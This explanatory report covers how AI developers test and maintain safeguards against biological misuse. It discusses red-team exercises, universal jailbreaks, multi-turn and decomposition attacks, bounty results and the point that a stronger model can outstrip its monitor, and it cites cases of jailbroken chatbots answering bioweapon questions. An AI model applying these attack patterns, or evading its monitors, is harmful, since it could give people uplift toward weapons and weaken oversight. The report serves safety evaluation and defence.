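# Keeping biological-misuse safeguards on AI systems effective over time: red-teaming, monitoring and jailbreak response

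## What is being protected and why one test is not enough

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude can explain a virology paper, find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and help design a protein. Biologists use this help for ordinary research, but the companies that make the models worry that a few people might use it to make a biological weapon. They therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop or deter harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help it is meant to withhold. People keep finding new jailbreaks and companies keep releasing new models, so a safeguard that passes a test before release may fail months later.

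### The same question from two people

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm, and it includes much of biology. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which parts of the influenza virus's surface change most from one winter to the next, to help choose what next year's vaccine should target. Someone planning harm could type the same question, so the wording doesn't show who is asking. The textbook answer is harmless either way, but this ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as questions move from what is known to how to do particular things in a laboratory.

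Removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether is hard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives two reasons in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The knowledge of sequences and pathogens that lets a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, and a model can develop a worrying ability by combining training material that looks benign.

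Judging the person instead of the question is also hard. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic found it hard to determine intent, especially where sophisticated users can hide their motives.

### How capable the models are

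OpenAI uses two capability thresholds for its models in biology. A model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Four tests of laboratory know-how inform that decision, each with a threshold derived from human experts' performance. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also computes an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

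| Test | Expert-based threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra clears three of the four thresholds, but clears one of those three (tacit knowledge) only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models. It calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies with human participants could change it. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of OpenAI's four tests for Critical. It came closest on a task that involved predicting which altered shells of a gene-therapy virus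 will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines similar thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2. It treated the model as CB-1, while conceding that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold.

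The benchmark scores alone would not have settled the second judgement. Opus 5 scored 59% on a virology test on which human experts average 22%, and across the automated tests it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the stronger model. Anthropic then gave both models the more realistic task of planning a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign and delivering 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced nothing, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. How far Opus 5 is from CB-2 is uncertain, because there were only three runs across the two models and Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, and said that judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

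These ratings have quickly become common. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level. By September 2026, OpenAI was applying the label even to GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model.

All of this measures what a model can write, but making a weapon also takes laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes a clear rise in biological test scores across model generations, but stresses that a would-be attacker must still acquire materials, find equipment and get protocols to work. The quantity that matters is uplift, which is how much the AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. Hong and colleagues tested for uplift from mid-2025 models in a randomised laboratory trial, published in February 2026, and found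 no significant effect on the primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome measure.

That trial is evidence against the most alarming reading of the benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the models it tested are more than a year older than Astra and a statistically non-significant result doesn't rule out some effect. Bettelheim and Owens, by contrast, cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, though the survey measured only what experts believe. Nobody has yet shown whether a 2026 model makes a novice dangerous, and the providers have chosen to act as if it might.

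### What a request meets on its way

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards resemble those the large providers now use. A request passes through them in roughly this order.

**Account checks** come before any request. The developer verifies the user's identity, mainly to make it harder for someone it later bans to open a new account. Some providers also block users in sanctioned countries, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that lists of sanctioned countries match actual threats imperfectly.

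**The input classifier** screens the request. A classifier is a separate model that scores inputs, outputs or internal activations for harmful content and can block them. The one Clymer and colleagues describe immediately rejects harmful requests and logs the incident. OpenAI uses two models. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches a sensitive topic. If it does, a slower reasoning model rates how risky the content is and determines whether to block it.

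**Refusal training** teaches the main model itself to decline dangerous requests or answer only their safe parts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, and answered 97.8% of benign ones.

The output classifier reads the question and answer together, so it can catch an answer that is more harmful than the question suggested. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's internal activations while it is writing. If the activations suggest the start of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a second check examines the text, then either resumes or stops it.

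**Later review** covers an account's activity over time, because a user may probe a sensitive subject repeatedly without any single request triggering a filter. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set level of risk to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer.

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues first suspends the account, then warns the user, and bans them only as a last step. It reports the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI has some steps short of a ban, such as applying a stricter refusal setting to the account or inviting the user to apply for trusted access, which gives vetted researchers capabilities that other users do not get.

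The influenza question should pass through all of these safeguards unnoticed. A request for help with a dangerous procedure should fail at several points, because each safeguard will miss some harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum speaks of imperfect guardrails with "uncorrelated failure modes", and the lack of correlation matters. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they miss independently, one in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same trick gets past all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers. Only testing can establish how independent the layers are under attack.

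Layers also don't need to be perfect to be useful. OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, so it worries less about a single answer slipping through than about steady access. If that is right, how long a bypass keeps working matters a great deal.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

Even on launch day, two tests of the same system can give different results. OpenAI's in-house figure for severe biological prompts was 99.8%. OpenAI also reports that when SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra with its own set of requests, the system refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two results are compatible because the tests used different questions and different standards for acceptable answers. But a buyer or regulator who had seen only one of them would have been misled.

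Far more people try to bypass a system's safeguards after release than before. If each attempt has a small chance p of finding a bypass, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, a red team (people or programs used to attack safeguards so that weaknesses can be found and fixed) that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding a bypass, and will most likely report that the system held. With a million attempts by the public, someone is practically certain to find one. This is only a sketch, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally skilled, but Clymer and colleagues likewise argue that the effectiveness of safeguards can change after deployment as the number of adversaries grows. They measure the strength of safeguards by the effort a bypass takes, and want the developer to keep measuring it.

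One successful jailbreak is enough if the finder shares it. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any harmful request in a category with little or no further effort, so people who can't break safeguards themselves can use it. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. In a hypothetical example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

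Attacks also improve over time. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models, and ran them with the production classifiers switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. The low figure shows how far a refusal score can fall when a good attacker targets a particular model. It does not describe ordinary traffic, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their effectiveness against older models. Astra's high figure deserves some credit, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. However, the attackers had developed these prompts against earlier models, and future attackers will be able to work against Astra itself.

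Providers also change their systems over time. Internal activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers again for each one, and an old test result provides little evidence of how well the new model and classifier work together. Results also don't carry over between models in the same family. In the same month as Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which refused 85.8% and 73.8% of the same high-risk biology prompts. Providers can at least check that previously fixed vulnerabilities remain fixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this purpose.

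As models become more capable, safeguard failures become more dangerous, even if the safeguards themselves don't change. A bypass that produced a muddled answer from a weaker model produces a competent one from a stronger model, so a failure rate that was tolerable for last year's model may be too high for this year's. Providers are also limited in what they can do alone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on proprietary models may eventually become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without safeguards.

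### Testing, monitoring and repair

Anthropic's Fable 5, a general-purpose model, is an early example of doubts about safeguards arising after release without an agreed procedure for handling them. According to SecureBio, the fear was that people could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's offensive cyber capabilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions and public access returned. SecureBio expects similar improvisation to be far more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to observe and measure.

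The alternative to a single test is to keep testing and repairing the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that tests each model before release and holds back any whose estimated risk is too high. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, using the same black markets, social media and new techniques that real users would. The developer then repairs weak safeguards, or in an extreme case restricts access, before the estimated risk reaches the limit. It also acts on what monitoring turns up, because real users find things that red teams don't.

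How well the loop works depends largely on its speed. Response time is the time from when a bypass first works on a deployed system until it no longer works there. It has four parts:

- Discovery runs from the first moment the bypass works until the provider learns of it, whether from its red team, its monitoring, a paid report or a public post.
- Triage is the time the provider takes to reproduce the bypass and judge how serious it is. OpenAI asks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, and then whether the model still does competent work under it.
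- The fix may be a retrained classifier, a change to the model or a tighter rule for certain accounts.
- Rollout lasts until the fix is running in every product through which people can reach the model.

The time to discovery is the hardest part of the response to measure, because it starts before the provider knows that the bypass exists. Suppose a bypass works for 20 days before anyone reports it, and triage then takes one day, the fix three and rollout one. The provider's records will show a five-day response, but the true response time is 25 days. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe updates its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, which in this example would save only three of the 25 days.

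## Measuring how much effort it takes to bypass safeguards

A provider can pay people to look for a bypass before a malicious user finds one, and record how long they take. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of red-teaming from benchmark tests by its adversarial setting and by the interaction between the human expert and the model. A red-teamer who gets a refusal tries something else, whereas benchmark questions are the same for every model.

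### How a red-team exercise works

A biology expert has to write the test requests, because a dull question about a laboratory step may help an attacker far more than one that sounds alarming. The requests also need to be varied enough that one lucky answer doesn't decide the result.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards also depends on who is attacking and what tools they have. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an article from The New York Times, describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm, which few novices could do. Access matters as much as skill. Testing is easier than a real attack if the provider never suspends the testers' accounts, but harder if the testers must stop after 20 hours and a real attacker has a year.

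Grading is not straightforward, since a model can appear to comply without giving useful information. Anthropic, for example, gives red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. The red-teamers look for a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model writes a rubric for each question and then counts how many of its criteria an answer meets. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

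The comparison with an unsafeguarded model distinguishes information the safeguards blocked from information the model lacked. But with the chosen cut-off of half, an attack that recovers 45% of the detail on every question counts as a success for the safeguards, even though 45% of the detail a strong model can provide could be more useful to an attacker than everything a weak model can provide. Rubrics of this kind also measure detail rather than accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer can score well.

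### Why hours say more than pass or fail

With graded answers and a clock, the provider can plot how many requests the testers have got answered after each hour of work. Suppose that equally skilled testers attack three systems with the same ten requests (the numbers are invented):

| Hours of testing | Requests answered, system A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
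| 7 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three systems fail a pass-or-fail test with a 40-hour limit, although testers bypass A within an hour and need most of a week to bypass C. System B's curve stays flat and then jumps, which is typical of a universal jailbreak, because testers spend nearly all their time finding it and almost none using it. On system C, each further answer takes about another five hours. B therefore protects slightly better than C against someone who needs one answer, but C protects much better against someone who needs many. If OpenAI is right that an attacker would need repeated troubleshooting, a provider should prefer C.

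The hours experts need to bypass safeguards do not measure risk on their own, because risk also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and when they give up.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, states that its red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model would give it with no safeguards at all. On a pass-or-fail test, then, every provider gets the same grade. The times tell the systems apart:

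| Comparison | Quicker to bypass | Slower to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with release dates six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

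The first row is the institute's best-known result, a roughly 40-fold rise in effort. This is real progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. For the older model, the tester only had to find and apply an attack that was already public. For the newer one, the red team had to invent an attack. If that attack had been published, the next person would presumably have needed only minutes too, until the provider fixed it. So the seven hours apply only to whoever develops the attack first. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but this is reassuring only as long as novices have to develop their own.

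Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes the gap in the third row to where companies have chosen to invest (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk). A social media screenshot of a new model producing something toxic is poor evidence about its biology safeguards, because the provider may have put its strongest defences around biology alone. Coverage is also uneven within biology, where AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

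The AI Security Institute (AISI) used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents to test whether more capable models are harder to manipulate. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, with how often a curated set of the competition's attacks succeeded. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight positive trend, but one far smaller than the 40-fold change that companies achieved by adding classifiers and extra training. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request and GPQA is a rough measure of ability, so the exact figure deserves little weight for biology. Still, the result weakens the case for leaving safeguards alone and expecting the next model to fix them. AISI also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it outstrips a weaker model that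 monitors it.

Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. His team has also been getting better at attacking for two years, so the times may understate the providers' progress. A system that takes the team seven hours now might have taken it longer earlier on.

### Newer figures, and a price in dollars

The AI Security Institute's times are for models from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of effort harder to interpret. If a team spends months building a tool that then breaks a new system overnight, the effort could be the months spent building it, the night it ran or the ten minutes someone spent starting it. OpenAI publishes refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra, but nobody can convert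 a percentage of refused prompts into the time a determined person would need to bypass the safeguards.

Effort can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) estimates how much an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a domain. It rates a model's safeguards in a domain as weak if the cost is below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that.

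In the simplest calculation, if a fraction p of candidate attacks are universal and each costs c dollars to test, an attacker expects to pay c/p to find one. If one in every 200 candidates is universal and each test costs $10, the expected cost is $2,000. Real attackers can spend less by trying each candidate on a few requests first and fully testing only the promising ones, so the leaderboard gives separate estimates for attackers who screen and those who don't.

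For some combinations of model and domain, none of the candidates was universal, so the leaderboard gives a lower bound of $14,200 at 95% confidence. The standard reasoning behind such bounds is that if 300 candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 100 would work, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success with more than 95% probability. At $10 per test, the attacker should then expect to spend at least $1,000. A bound like this only covers attacks drawn from the same pool as the tested ones, so it doesn't apply to someone with a new technique. $14,200 is also not a large sum for a group seriously trying to build a weapon, so "strong" here means strong compared with other models.

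The effort needed to find a jailbreak would matter less if using one made the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of this with two older attacks on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. But to them, the gap between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less. A few months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title, using jailbreaks that included substantive ones from red-teaming partnerships with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Providers should therefore not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

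### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's bounty tests are unusually informative because the company published the number of failed attempts along with the successes. The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, held up well enough to be promising but were expensive to run. They added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Anthropic then kept attacking the design and rebuilding it. Cunningham and colleagues report four rounds, with red-teamers working through a bounty programme that the security company HackerOne helped to run:

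| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
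| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the production version adds a little under 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 23% for the first design. At that cost, a provider can keep the safeguard on for all traffic and has less reason to weaken it when money is tight.

Refusals fell from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 to the 0.05% it measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. Most of that fall is not due to the new architecture, because the rebuilt first design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate versions refused less than the production one.

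Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. That rate, 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, is the lowest of the four, but it rests on a single event. If the production version were no better than the first design, 198,000 attempts should have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, because people refine the same idea many times. The rounds also tested safeguards on different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounty structure between rounds. The newer system is probably harder to break, but these results don't show how much harder.

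The times did not rise steadily with each version. The red-teamers reported that the four complete bypasses of the first design took an average of 27 hours. The one complete bypass of the second system took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours, though none of them worked on all eight questions.

The table's zero for the two-stage version reflects 569,000 attempts by participants in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and better methods, including automated tools. The production version's zero comes from about a third as many attempts, and it would be unwise to conclude more from it than that this group found no universal jailbreak in the time it had.

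### Bug bounties as a measurement

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness. OpenAI has changed the terms of its biology bounty several times. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025), announced in July, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) kept the rewards and specified that the prompt must not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), announced in April, reduced the ten questions to five.

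In July 2026 OpenAI turned the exercise into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000, according to *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the programme after 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6, and promised to tell participants about later changes.

A continuing programme suits changing safeguards better than a contest that lasts a few weeks, but an unclaimed reward is hard to interpret. It could mean that the system is strong, that few skilled people applied, or that someone found a jailbreak and preferred to keep it. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how many people tried and for how long, and the confidentiality agreement lets OpenAI decide whether to publish that. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is sensible, but withholding the number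 of hours spent is harder to justify.

The change from ten questions to five also makes results from different years hard to compare. An attack that works on any given question with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, would clear all five questions about 33% of the time and all ten about 11% of the time. The same attack is about three times as likely to count as universal under the newer rule, though the newer questions may be harder. Anthropic and *AI Security Leaderboard* each use yet another threshold.

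### Retesting after each update

Providers update their systems often, and human red-teaming is too slow and expensive to repeat each time. Automated retesting can replace some of it. The provider keeps every attack that has worked before, has a program generate variations, and runs the whole collection whenever it changes the model or a classifier. It also needs to test ordinary scientific questions, because an update that blocks more attacks may be blocking more requests of every kind.

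Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, built a small version of such a system around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that was already old. One filter checks the prompt, the model answers, and a second filter checks the answer. An attacking program then changes its prompts based on the result. Anything that gets through becomes a new filter rule and a new training example for the model, and the loop repeats.

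Retraining the model cut the success rate of attacks from 59.7% to 3.0% on a large adversarial set, and from 30% to 10% on a separate set of 60 prompts. The remaining success rate was more than three times as high on the second set, so quoting either result alone could mislead. At their strictest setting, the filters blocked 43% of safe prompts and still missed 27% of harmful ones.

The automated attacker then found no successful jailbreak "under the tested protocol", a qualification Meng and Zhang are right to include. Their balanced set held 30 harmful prompts, and zero successes in 30 tries would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. More prompts would fix that, but the attacker would still try only the kinds of attack it can generate. Meng and Zhang list multi-turn attacks and multilingual prompts among the things still to add. Each success also feeds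 back into the defences, so the system gets steadily better at stopping this particular attacker, whether or not it improves against others.

A partial remedy is to keep some attackers out of the training, as OpenAI did with Astra. Even so, retesting mostly catches old vulnerabilities that an update has reintroduced. To find new ones, providers still need people or programs that can generate new kinds of attacks.

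### Making results comparable

Regulators and customers cannot compare these figures to tell which system is safest. AISI reports hours, Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, *AI Security Leaderboard* reports dollars, and OpenAI reports refusal percentages. They also use different requests and different definitions of success.

GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, proposes a remedy. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles:

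- Companies should report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They should also report robustness in a standard way, covering how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
- They should report on each major way of deploying a model, because the same model may carry different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
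- They should specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological harm, even within one capability tier, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.
- They should introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science, and add other oversight wherever they relax the model's own restrictions.

The first principle would do the most to resolve the confusion described above. Its second half, a standard way of measuring effort, is easy to overlook but probably more valuable than the shared benchmark. Providers have an incentive to train towards a fixed benchmark, and it becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, whereas a standard way of measuring effort can still be used when attacks change. Anyone using it would have to report who the testers were, what tools and access they had, how many hours they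 spent, which requests they tried, what share were answered, and what counted as an answer. Companies could report all of this without revealing a working jailbreak.

Reporting robustness separately for each deployment matters because AISI found that looser forms of access, such as interfaces that leave out some safeguards, can introduce their own weaknesses. A single robustness figure for a model could apply only to its best-protected version, while some customers use a less protected one.

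As a precedent, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM*, a standard for how companies should report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. *STREAM* covers how dangerous a model could be, whereas GovAI's standard covers how well the safeguards contain it. Safeguard tests are harder to standardise because attackers, unlike benchmark questions, change over time. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly look at the safeguards on the model and neglect account checks and monitoring after release. It sketches a preliminary framework of composite "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these.

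### Who tests independently

A common format helps less if companies fill it in by themselves. Anthropic employees wrote the whole Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, for example, though to their credit they reported the bypasses found outside the bounty. AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI had each attacked versions of that system too. AISI has also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, reporting attacks and helping to defend against them.

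AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so the companies have a good deal of control over what the institute sees and when. SecureBio makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to give selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong cyber capabilities. It argues that this worked only because one company chose to act responsibly, and that there was no lasting system behind it.

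Outside evaluators could learn more by working inside a company, with access to its logs and to each safeguard separately. They could check the count of failed attempts, confirm that the tested version is the one customers use, and test whether the safeguards fail independently. They would still need the company's permission and the freedom to publish results the company doesn't like.

The British government is expanding its capacity to test AI models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. The October 2026 budget gave it a further £120 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

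The same round of announcements created an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing and model credits. In the government's description, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Hindustan Times also lists stopping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon among the lab's objectives, which might suggest that it will test safeguards. If it did so later, it would be examining the products of two of its main backers. For now, AISI looks likely to remain the British body that does this testing.

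## Testing safeguards against multi-step attacks

Most of the red-team exercises described so far use openly harmful questions and grade each answer separately, but attackers can be less direct. In a multi-turn attack, they work gradually toward withheld help within one conversation. In a decomposition attack, they seek it through separate requests that each look harmless. A safeguard that does well against direct questions can still fail against either method.

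### Where the harm becomes visible

Suppose Maya's friends are planning a surprise party and she wants to spoil it by finding out when and where it is. She knows it will be on one of four evenings, Thursday to Sunday, at one of four restaurants, so there are 16 possibilities.

Imagine a woman who wants information that her friend would refuse to give if he knew her aim. If she asks outright, her aim is obvious from that one message, and he refuses. She could instead chat to him for half an hour, moving gradually from his weekend plans to his favourite restaurants. No single question would reveal her aim, but anyone who overheard the whole conversation would recognise it.

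Or she could ask four guests one question each. Her brother can babysit on Thursday and Friday, which leaves the weekend. A colleague will be away on Sunday. A vegetarian friend never eats at either of the town's two steakhouses, and a neighbour says the Thai restaurant has closed for repairs. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

Suppose someone checks each answer separately for whether it gives away the party. Each answer alone leaves at least eight possibilities, so all four pass. Stricter checks wouldn't help much, because they would have to stop people from telling Maya when they can babysit. Only someone who sees the four answers together can tell what she is doing.

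### Cisco's tests

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had bypassed the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also gives attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure is probably not a biology result, because it matches the top of a range published in May in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on 15 models that covers many kinds of harmful requests, from hate speech to bomb threats.

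Conley and Chang report 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. Six of the models show how much the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
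| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, although a buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would think the two models about equally safe. The two Grok rows are for the same model with one setting changed, so a result for one configuration may not hold for another.

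Nova 2 Lite is the exception, because multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against it than single prompts did. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns shouldn't make attacks less successful. The most likely explanation is that the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks differed in difficulty or subject. If so, the gap between the columns doesn't cleanly measure the effect of extra turns. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal.

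The grading is also coarse, since each attack counts only as a success or a failure, depending on whether the attacker met the objective. Conley and Chang took these labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them. The percentages are success rates per attack, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. On the other hand, attacks might succeed less often against a finished product, which may add content filters that the tests left out. Each model faced only five attacks on most subjects, too few to rank models on any one subject such as biology.

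It is also unclear whether the answers from the biology conversations would have given anyone real uplift. Digital Trends calls them "potentially dangerous" in its account of the Journal's investigation, but mentions no grading method or comparison with a search engine or a weaker model. Experts judged some ChatGPT answers "dangerously accurate", but those came from real users' conversations, not Cisco's tests.

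AI companies' standard reply to findings like these is that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave this reply after the New York Times reported in April 2026 on conversations in which biosecurity experts had obtained detailed and worrying answers from chatbots. The reply is fair for any single fact but less convincing for a long conversation, because finding the right facts and fitting them together also takes work. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", which a search engine is much less likely to do. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or only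 make existing information easier to find. To settle this, a tester would have to run the same task with and without the chatbot, and neither Cisco's published report nor the press accounts describe such a comparison.

### How harmless answers add up

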